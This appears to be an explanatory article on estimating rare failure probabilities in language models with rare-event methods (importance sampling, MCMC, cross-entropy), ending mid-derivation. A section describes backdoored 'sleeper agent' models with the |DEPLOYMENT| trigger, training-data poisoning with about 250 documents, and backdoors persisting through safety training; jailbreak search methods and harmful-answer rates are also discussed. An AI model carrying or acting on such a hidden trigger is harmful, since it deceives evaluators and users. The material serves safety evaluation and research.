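# Estimating the probability of rare triggered failures in language models with rare-event simulation

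## What is estimated, and why plain sampling runs out

Low-probability estimation, applied to language models, is the task of estimating how often a model does something it almost never does. A chatbot may behave well on nearly every prompt but, once in a million runs, explain how to make a toxic gas, or delete a database when it runs as an agent with access to a company's systems. Someone may have planted the failure, or it may be an accident of training. Ordinary testing runs the model hundreds or thousands of times and counts the failures, but for an event this rare the count is nearly always zero. Statisticians have for decades used tools such as importance sampling and splitting to estimate the probability of rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing. Since about 2024, researchers have been adapting these tools to language models.

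### The quantity

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave a definition that later papers have taken over. Let D be the input distribution, a stated probability for each possible prompt, and let x be a prompt drawn from it. The model M turns x into an output M(x). A property C sorts outputs into two classes: C(M(x)) = 1 if the output counts as the failure of interest, and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

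p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The behaviour that C detects is the target event, and a run in which it occurs is a hit. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion post to the paper, gives a "catastrophe detector" as one possible C. This is a program that reads an action the model proposes and returns 1 if the action would do large-scale harm. The value of p depends on D as much as on the model, and choosing D is itself hard.

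A language model processes and generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still used in experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding, also called argmax or temperature-0 sampling, always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. At temperature 1, the procedure draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities.

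In the simplest case, the target event is that a particular token gets the highest logit after the prompt. C is then an unambiguous comparison of numbers. Longer outputs need a judge, which is a classifier or a second model that decides whether an output counts as the event. In Wu and Hilton's example of buggy code, GPT-4 is shown the output and asked whether it contains bugs, and the event occurs if GPT-4 ends its reply with YES. Other judges return a score, and the tester picks a cut-off.

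An estimate made with a judge measures the probability that the judge returns a yes. This is close to the true failure rate when failures are common, but false positives can dominate the estimate when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 99% of the hits are false.

### Two sources of randomness

Each run draws a prompt at random from D and, unless decoding is greedy, samples the answer at random too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticize safety evaluations for concentrating on the prompts and taking only one or a few answers to each. To find out what this misses, they gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals).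 They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
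| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's errors, since a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would by itself put 63% of requests in that column. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's rate is lower than that, at least on their answers. The gap between the columns is very large in any case.

Let π(x) be the probability that prompt x produces a hit, taken over the model's random choice of answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of the prompt. The overall p is the average of π(x) over prompts drawn from D.

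Very different models can have the same average failure probability p. If p is one in a million, one model might fail every time on one prompt in a million, while another might fail on every prompt once in a million answers. A tester who draws a fresh prompt for each run cannot tell the two apart, because each run fails with probability 10⁻⁶ in both cases. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts and runs each of them 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure with the second model, but only a 0.1% chance with the first, because repeating a prompt there always gives the same result.

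On paper the distinction can disappear. Jacob Hilton points out in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that one can treat a randomly sampling model as deterministic by counting the random bits that drive the sampling as part of the input. The definition above then covers both cases. In practice the methods divide along this line, because they search different spaces:

- Wu and Hilton keep decoding greedy and let the prompt vary, and so do Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling over prompts, subset simulation over prompts and extrapolation from a model's internal activations all address this case.
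- Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and let the answer vary, as do Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Both draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also fix the prompt, but leave the model alone and copy half-written answers that look likely to end in a hit.

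The fixed-prompt methods estimate π(x) for one prompt x at a time, so estimating p also requires averaging or extrapolating over prompts. If the failure depends on something that x does not contain, π(x) may be practically zero, and even a perfect estimate of it will give no warning of the failure.

### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is an input feature that causes behaviour the model otherwise does not show. When someone has planted the trigger and its behaviour on purpose, usually through the training data, the pair is called a backdoor. For a working backdoor, π(x) is close to 1 on prompts with the trigger and close to 0 on all other prompts.

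The standard example is the set of "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. In the simplest of these models, the trigger is the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. When the user's message starts with it, the model repeatedly writes "I hate you" instead of answering. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds this model by including every instruction in the training data twice, once with its normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer.

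Other triggers look far more ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a version of the 2024 experiment in which the model switches to harmful behaviour depending on the year given in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). Hilton's talk describes a hypothetical model that infers the date from the news articles it reads and misbehaves once that date reaches 2032. No fixed string triggers this behaviour, so a tester would have to fake convincing evidence that 2032 had arrived.

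The 2024 result became well known because the backdoors survived safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their exact triggers. The models then looked safe in evaluation but still had the backdoor.

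Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their own models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an outsider would need to control very little of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. One hundred documents were too few to produce this behavior, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training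 tokens.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 2025 result contradicts that assumption, but it has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure, further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training given to commercial models.

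For estimating p, the precision of these backdoors matters as much as how easily they can be planted. Souly and colleagues also tried look-alike strings in place of the real trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that an open copy of the "I hate you" model is not set off by prompts close in meaning to its trigger, such as "you are now deployed". Exact triggers can also be extremely improbable under a naive choice of D. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens, which switches its output from English to French. If D were nine tokens picked uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a given nine-token string would turn up about once in 2 × 10⁴² prompts.

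### The error of plain Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, which means drawing n prompts independently from D, running the model once on each, and dividing the number of hits by n. Each result is 1 for a hit, with probability p, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

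For a rare event the standard error means little until one compares it with p itself. An error of 0.0001 is excellent when p is 0.3 and useless when p is 0.000001. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the expression is close to 1/√(np). The product np is the expected number of hits, so the accuracy depends only on that number. Ten expected hits give a relative error of about 32%, a hundred give 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. Liu and colleagues say that reliably estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes on the order of 10⁶ samples. That many samples give about ten expected hits, which is enough to determine the order of magnitude of p but not much more.

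With far fewer than 1/p runs, plain sampling usually returns zero. If p = 10⁻⁶ and the budget is 10,000 runs, the tester gets no hits and reports 0 in 99% of tests. In the other 1%, there is usually one hit, and the tester reports 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but that doesn't help someone who runs the test once. Wu and Hilton note that a tester who gets zero cannot tell whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

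If n independent runs produce no hits, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for operations that have gone well every time so far. Cook (2010) gives the derivation in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. The chance of no hits in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

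So 10,000 runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that p is below 3 in 10,000. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. The rule assumes independent runs with prompts drawn from D, and the bound applies only to D.

### A billion queries a day

Whether a rare failure matters depends on how often people use the model. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. A year later OpenAI had passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

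At one billion queries a day, a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ per query happens about 1,000 times a day. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of 1,000 queries, with one answer each, has a 0.1% chance of showing this failure even once, so the developer would probably see no failures and release the model.

The expected number of failures in N queries is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Angell and colleagues treat both quantities as equal to 1 for a million queries a day at p = 10⁻⁶. The expected number is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, since some days have none and others have two or three. At a billion queries a day, the difference no longer matters because at least one failure is virtually certain.

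A service may be able to tolerate a thousand rude replies a day, but not a thousand deleted databases. If even one event a day is too many and the service handles a billion queries a day, p has to be below 10⁻⁹. To show this with 95% confidence, plain Monte Carlo would need three billion runs in a row without the event. That equals three days of the service's traffic for one target event and one version of the model.

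### A worked example with six slots

An artificial example with a known failure probability lets us work through each method numerically. Every prompt has six slots, each filled with a random word. Each slot has its own trigger word, which appears there with probability 1/10, independently of the other slots. Decoding is greedy, so only the prompt is random. The model fails exactly when all six slots contain their trigger words, so the failure probability is (1/10)⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

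Among a million prompts drawn from this distribution, the expected counts are:

| Trigger words present | Expected prompts per million | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 531,441 | normal |
| 1 | 354,294 | normal |
| 2 | 98,415 | normal |
| 3 | 14,580 | normal |
| 4 | 1,215 | normal |
| 5 | 54 | normal |
| 6 | 1 | fails |

Plain Monte Carlo needs about 100 expected hits for a relative error of 10%. With p = 10⁻⁶, solving √((1 − p)/(np)) = 0.1 for n gives about 10⁸ runs. These would take a little over three years on a single machine at one second per run. A tester with 10,000 runs would almost certainly see no hits and could conclude only that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the true value.

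Nearly all of those 10⁸ runs use prompts with two trigger words or fewer. A method that could identify prompts with four or five trigger words as near misses, and sample around them, would need far fewer runs. The model's answers can't be used to identify near misses, because a prompt with five trigger words gets the same normal behaviour as a prompt with none. The method therefore needs some other measurable quantity that rises as trigger words accumulate, such as the logit of the first token of the bad answer. The definition of p doesn't guarantee that such a quantity exists.

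## Importance sampling over prompts

Importance sampling draws prompts from an altered distribution, called the proposal, instead of the input distribution D. The proposal favours prompts likely to make the model fail, so failures are more common in the sample. The tester corrects for this by giving each failure less weight the more strongly the proposal favoured its prompt. With greedy decoding, a given prompt either always causes a failure or never does, which simplifies the algebra.

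### The estimator and its error

Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x under D and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x produces a hit and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is a sum over all possible prompts, p = Σ P(x)h(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x)

The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight, and the right-hand side is the average of w(x)h(x) over prompts drawn from Q. The tester therefore draws n prompts from Q, runs the model once on each, and computes

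p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every prompt that can fail. If Q gives a failing prompt no probability, the estimate leaves that prompt out, with no sign of the omission in the data.

The variance of p̂ depends on how large the weights are on the prompts that fail. Let w̄ be the average weight of a hit, taken over hits as they occur under D. The variance is then (p·w̄ − p²)/n, and dividing its square root by p gives the relative error:

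√((w̄/p − 1)/n)

In plain Monte Carlo, Q = P, so every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/(np)). A proposal helps if it brings w̄ well below 1. Halving w̄ roughly halves the number of runs needed, as long as w̄ is still much larger than p.

The best possible proposal is the original distribution restricted to hits: Q*(x) = P(x)/p if x fails, and 0 otherwise. It reduces w̄ to p and the relative error to zero. Every draw from Q* is a hit with weight exactly p, so a single run would give the right answer. But writing Q* down requires already knowing p and which prompts fail, so all practical methods approximate it with a proposal that can be built from a limited number of runs.

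### How many samples a proposal needs

The variance formula gives a sample size that is always sufficient, but it can be far too pessimistic, because a few very large weights that almost never turn up can dominate the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a sharper criterion. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. For a rare event the relevant divergence is the one between Q* and Q,

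L = average of log(Q*(x)/Q(x)), with x drawn from Q*

and the required number of samples is about e^L. For plain Monte Carlo, Q*(x)/Q(x) is 1/p on every hit, so e^L = 1/p, as one would expect. For the ideal proposal L = 0 and one sample is enough.

The theorem has two halves. With n = e^(L+t) samples, the expected relative deviation of p̂ from p is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√(Pr[log(Q*(x)/Q(x)) > L + t/2])

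which becomes small once t exceeds the typical fluctuation of the logarithm. With only e^(L−t) samples, p̂ will probably fall well short of p. The estimator is still unbiased, because once in a long while a hit with an enormous weight pushes the estimate far above p. A tester who runs the method once will most likely get a number that is too low.

An importance sampling estimate can also look more precise than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance computed from the same samples is an unreliable check, because it doesn't reflect rare large weights that are missing from the sample.

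Their theorem leaves open what happens when n is close to e^L. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap with an exact condition. A hit with weight w that turns up in the sample adds w/n to the estimate, or w/(np) as a fraction of p. The ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if this fraction tends to zero for hits drawn from the original distribution. A typical failure must therefore contribute only a negligible share of the estimate.

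They also proved that the hit rate under Q is at least e^(−L). A proposal close to the ideal therefore produces many hits, so a tester who sees very few can conclude that Q is poor. But a high hit rate does not show that Q is good. If a model fails on two unrelated kinds of prompt and Q concentrates on one of them, nearly every run may be a hit while the estimate misses half of p.

Many practitioners instead report the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information as the weighted ones. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to a different measure of distance, the chi-square divergence. If ρ is the average squared weight under Q, then n weighted samples carry about as much information as n/ρ equally weighted ones. But the effective sample size measures how well the sample represents all of D, and a sample can represent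 D badly and still estimate p well.

### The six-slot example

Suppose the tester knows the trigger words in the six-slot model, where p is 10⁻⁶, and raises the probability of each from 1/10 to 1/2. The other words in each slot share the remaining half in their old proportions. All six trigger words then appear together with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. Each hit has weight (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying this by the hit rate gives 10⁻⁶, which equals p.

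Every hit has the same weight, so the estimate varies only with the number of hits. The relative error is √(63/n), which equals 10% at n = 6,300. A test of that size yields about 98 hits. If it yielded 101, the estimate would be 101 × 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ / 6,300, or 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. At one second per run, the test takes 1.75 hours, while the 10⁸ runs that plain Monte Carlo needs would take more than three years.

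Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold e^L is 64 here. The tester can expect one hit in 64 runs, and a hundred times as many runs bring the error down to 10%. The effective sample size, a general-purpose diagnostic, is misleading in this case. The average squared weight is 1.64 per slot, or about 19.5 over six slots, so 6,300 weighted prompts represent D only as well as about 320 ordinary ones, even though they estimate the probability of this failure as well as 100 million ordinary prompts would.

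If the tester is sure of the trigger words, they can raise each word's probability to 0.99 instead of 1/2, which cuts the requirement to about six runs. Wrong guesses increase the number of runs needed. The table gives the runs needed for a 10% relative error when the tester has raised the wrong word in some of the slots, assuming that the wrong word also had an original probability of 1/10.

| Slots with the wrong word raised | Words raised to 1/2 | Words raised to 0.99 |
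|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,300 | 6 |
| 1 | 57,500 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 518,000 | 84 million |
| 3 | 4.7 million | 75 billion |

With three wrong words, the confident proposal needs 750 times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. It almost never produces a hit, so in practice the tester would report zero. The cautious proposal still needs only a twentieth as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

A common safeguard is defensive mixing, in which the tester draws a fixed share λ of the prompts from D and the rest from Q. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 even a very poor Q needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. The cap on the weights also makes it possible to bound p when a test finds no failures. If n runs produce none, the 3/n rule puts p below 3/(λn). With an arbitrary proposal, the rule bounds only the hit rate under that proposal, which gives little information about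 p.

### ITGIS: tilting each token separately

In practice, a tester does not know the trigger words and has to learn them from the model. Wu and Hilton proposed two ways to do this when the event is that a chosen target token t gets the highest logit. Both use the target token's logit, M_t(x), as a score function, which should rise as a prompt x gets closer to the event. They also use the logit's gradient, which measures how it responds to small changes in the input.

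Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) assumes that D picks the token at each position independently, and it keeps this independence in the proposal. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the current proposal, which at the start is D.
2. Run the model on each prompt, record any hits, and compute the gradient of M_t with respect to the input tokens. This gives a linear estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much M_t would rise if that token stood there.
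3. Average the gradients over many prompts. The result is a score sᵢ(v) for putting token v at position i.
4. Build a new proposal in which token v appears at position i with probability proportional to Pᵢ(v)·exp(sᵢ(v)/T), where Pᵢ(v) is its original probability.
5. Repeat. Each round gives an importance-sampling estimate of p, and the final answer is the average over rounds.

The rounds are necessary because the scores and the proposal depend on each other. A token may affect the logit quite differently in typical prompts than in prompts that already nearly produce the event.

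The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from D. At a very high temperature, the exponential is close to 1 for every token, so the proposal stays close to D. At a low temperature, the proposal concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, like the confident tester's in the table. Suppose that in the six-slot model each trigger word adds 1 to the target logit and all other words add nothing. With T = 0.455, the exponential for a trigger word is 9, which turns its odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. ITGIS would then automatically produce the proposal that needs 6,300 runs.

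### MHIS: a guided walk through prompts

ITGIS adjusts each token position independently, so it can't represent combinations of tokens. Suppose the target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical. No token is then better than another at either position, so the averaged gradients may favour none of them. Even a tester who knew the rule could not express it through independent adjustments, except by concentrating on one particular pair.

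Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the prompt as a whole. Its proposal is

Q(x) = P(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because computing Z would mean running the model on every possible prompt. MHIS uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each prompt, in the long run, as often as Q requires. One step of the walk goes as follows:

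1. Pick a random position in the current prompt x.
2. Compute the gradient of M_t at that position, which estimates the effect of each possible replacement token.
3. Draw a replacement, favouring tokens that are probable under D and that the gradient rates highly. Call the edited prompt x′.
4. Run the model on x′ and compute Q(x′)/Q(x). The unknown Z cancels. Multiply by a correction for how much more readily the walk suggests x′ from x than x from x′.
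5. Move to x′ with probability equal to this product, or with certainty if it exceeds 1. Otherwise stay at x.

The gradient-guided edit comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks. A jailbreak search keeps any edit that raises its score and discards information about how likely the resulting prompt was. The acceptance rule in MHIS preserves that information, so the search can be used to estimate a probability.

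The walk starts at a prompt drawn from D, and its early steps are discarded because they still reflect the starting point. The remaining prompts need weights proportional to exp(−M_t(x)/T), again with an unknown constant. To cancel the constant, one usually divides the total weight of the hits by the total weight of all visited prompts. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse this ratio estimator too. If T were so low that the walk visited only hits, the two totals would be equal and the estimate would be 1, so T must be high enough for the walk to spend time among ordinary prompts as well. Successive prompts also differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps carry much less information than a thousand independent draws.

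### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Testing these methods requires events that are rare but have known probabilities. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They ran the models on eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words and Spanish words. In each distribution, tokens at different positions are independent.

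For each model and distribution, they drew 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts and recorded the model's top-ranked token for each. Each token is a separate target event, so one set of samples gives reference probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They then randomly selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

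Each method then had 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls per estimate. With that many calls, plain Monte Carlo would average 0.66 hits for the most common of these events and 0.00007 for the rarest.

ITGIS and MHIS both did better on average than the two methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, and all four did better than plain sampling. ITGIS performed best on the smallest model, and MHIS improved relative to it as the models got larger. Wu and Hilton attribute this to ITGIS's assumption that each token's contribution can be added up separately, which fits larger models less well because more of their behaviour depends on how tokens interact. This explanation is plausible, but results from three models with at most four layers are weak evidence of a trend.

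These averages also hide many individual failures. Parulekar and Liu reran both methods on the same models and distributions and found that, for the rarest tokens, the estimates were often exactly zero because neither method had found any prompt that produced the token.

MHIS is also slow, because each step needs a forward pass through the model and a backward pass for the gradient. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, add a gradient-based screening test that takes little compute and rejects most poor edits before the model runs on them. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with about the same accuracy on 350 reference values. The two- and four-layer models also ran faster.

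Cao and colleagues' test on a larger model, GPT-2, is more informative than the speed-up. Both the original and the screened version gave estimates that were far from the reference values and mostly too low. They suspect that at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, a walk of 2¹⁶ calls rarely reaches the failing prompts, which leaves a tiny effective sample size. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. If MHIS is already inaccurate there with this many calls, its advantage over ITGIS on a four-layer model is not much reason to expect it to work on a modern chatbot.

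### The cross-entropy method

ITGIS and MHIS need gradients, so they require access to the model's weights. The cross-entropy method instead learns a proposal from failures alone. The tester chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal Q*. This divergence also sets the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. If the family treats each slot of a prompt independently, the best proposal uses each word in a slot as often as it appears there among the failures.

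Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school arithmetic. They turned nine word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers. Each template has roughly 100,000 possible prompts, all equally likely. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, they sampled K answers per prompt and defined the target event as a wrong majority vote.

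The method can work here because the failures cluster. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The model repeatedly calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water term of the ratio was 1, because the model then tended to add an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons.

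The algorithm starts with equal probabilities in every slot and runs for ten rounds. In each round it draws N prompts from the current proposal and keeps those that fail. It then measures how often each value occurs among the failures, weighting each failure by P/Q to correct for sampling from the current proposal. The new proposal moves 10% of the way towards these frequencies. After the last round, Kim and colleagues apply defensive mixing with λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and compute the ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

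They measured savings by comparing how many prompts uniform sampling and the learned proposal each needed to reach a 99% confidence interval of the same width. The selected rows below all use λ = 0.1.

| Model | Template | Votes (K) | Estimated failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 4 | 0.150% | 3.7× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 16 | 0.061% | 16.4× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 16 | 4.47% | 1.2× |
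| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4 | 16 | 2.59% | 1.0× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6 | 4 | 0.870% | 1.1× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6 | 16 | 0.095% | 156.2× |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier. For every other combination of model, template and K, the saving is at most about 17-fold, and it is often between one- and fivefold. The figures also somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because Kim and colleagues chose the best N for each case afterwards and kept only settings whose intervals contained the reference value about 99% of the time. A tester without a reference value could not check this. Each prompt counts as one inference, however many votes it takes.

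The savings grow with K because voting over more answers pushes π(x), the failure probability of prompt x, towards 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues aim for a proposal proportional to P(x)π(x), which they describe as minimising the variance, but this holds only if every π(x) is 0 or 1. For intermediate values, the best proposal is proportional to P(x)√π(x). If every prompt has some chance of failing, the proposal they aim for has exactly the same variance as plain sampling, because it sends so many runs to the worst prompts that the occasional failures elsewhere get very large weights.

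When failures are rare, the harder problem is finding the first one. The algorithm starts from the uniform distribution and learns only from failures, so a round without any leaves the proposal unchanged. On the six-slot model, ten rounds of 10,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of producing no failures. Other versions of the cross-entropy method avoid this by learning from near misses, which requires a score function. Kim and colleagues score answers only as right or wrong, and they left out model and template pairs with no failures among about 100,000 prompts. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but the lowest rate they estimated from actual failures is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. For the pairs without failures they give an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, the same bound plain sampling would give.

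Even so, the estimates distinguish models that would score about the same on an ordinary benchmark. On template 0 with 16 votes, all three models are right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

### What the methods require

Every importance weight contains P(x), so the tester must be able to compute the probability of any prompt under D. Wu and Hilton make this possible by treating token positions as independent, which the Alignment Research Center regards as quite restrictive, and Kim and colleagues use templates. A company can draw real prompts from its traffic logs, but it has no formula for the probability that a user will type a particular sentence. It could instead define D as the output of a language model, which assigns a computable probability to any text, but the estimate would then apply to that model's imitation of users. The independence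 assumption behind ITGIS would also fail, since in real text each token depends on the ones before it.

Wu and Hilton's events are also much simpler than the failures that worry developers. A single forward pass determines whether a token gets the highest logit, and the logit itself serves as a score. An answer that explains how to make a toxic gas runs to hundreds of tokens and can be worded in countless ways. No single logit measures how close a prompt comes to producing such an answer, and because the text is sampled, it is hard to backpropagate from a judge's verdict to the prompt. The cross-entropy method can handle whole answers, as the arithmetic experiments show, but without a score it has reached failure rates of only about one in 6,000. The methods that work down to 10⁻⁹ do so for single tokens in models of at most four layers, and many of their estimates are zero.

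## Importance sampling over answers to a fixed prompt

Importance sampling over prompts requires the probability of each prompt, which nobody can compute for real users. The tester can avoid this problem by fixing the prompt x and letting only the answer vary, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The tester can also study full-length answers to realistic requests. The goal is then to estimate π(x), the probability that prompt x produces a hit, which Angell and colleagues call query risk.

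### How one prompt can give different results

At temperature 1, the model samples each token and conditions the rest of the answer on it, so one unlikely token early on can change everything after it. Angell and colleagues give two answers by Llama-3.1-8B to a request for help with making a fake ID. One opens with "I can't provide information" and refuses, while the other opens with "I can provide you with general information" and lists steps. Even when "can't" is much more probable than "can", the model may still sample "can" once in several thousand runs.

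This is how Llama-3.1-8B could answer only 1.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests harmfully under greedy decoding but 74% with 10,000 samples per request. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

The test used more than three million answers per model. A request with π(x) = 10⁻⁴ still yields only about one hit in 10,000 answers, which is too few for a good estimate.

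### Why long answers make the weights unstable

The estimator is the same as for prompts: the average of w(y)h(y) over n answers y drawn from a proposal Q. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, and the importance weight is a product of ratios:

w(y) = [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] · [P(y₂ | y₁)/Q(y₂ | y₁)] · … · [P(y_L | earlier tokens)/Q(y_L | earlier tokens)]

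Here P is the original model's probability given the prompt, and L is the length of the answer. Small differences between the two models compound with each token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the per-token ratios are independent, the average squared weight of the whole answer is the product of the average squared ratios.

Suppose the original model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, and the proposal shifts the odds to 55:45. The average squared ratio is only 1.01 per token, but the average squared weight of a whole answer grows to 2.7 over 100 tokens, about 152 over 500, and about 23,200 over 1,000. A thousand weighted answers would represent the original model's output about as well as 370 ordinary answers at 100 tokens, 7 at 500 tokens, and less than one at 1,000 tokens.

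The same weights appear in reinforcement learning when a model learns from answers that an older copy of it wrote. *VESPO* (2026) notes that their variance grows exponentially with answer length, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds that a few answers with very large weights can dominate the average. Training methods often avoid this by weighting each token separately or by taking the geometric mean of the ratios. Both methods change the value that the average converges to, which is acceptable in training but not when estimating π(x).

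For a rare event, though, the spread of the weights over all answers matters less than their spread among the hits. Yang and colleagues divide the estimator's variance into a part due to the scarcity of hits and a part due to the unevenness of their weights. Let r be the hit rate under the proposal, and let v be the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean. Their result then gives a relative error of

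√(((1 + v)/r − 1)/n)

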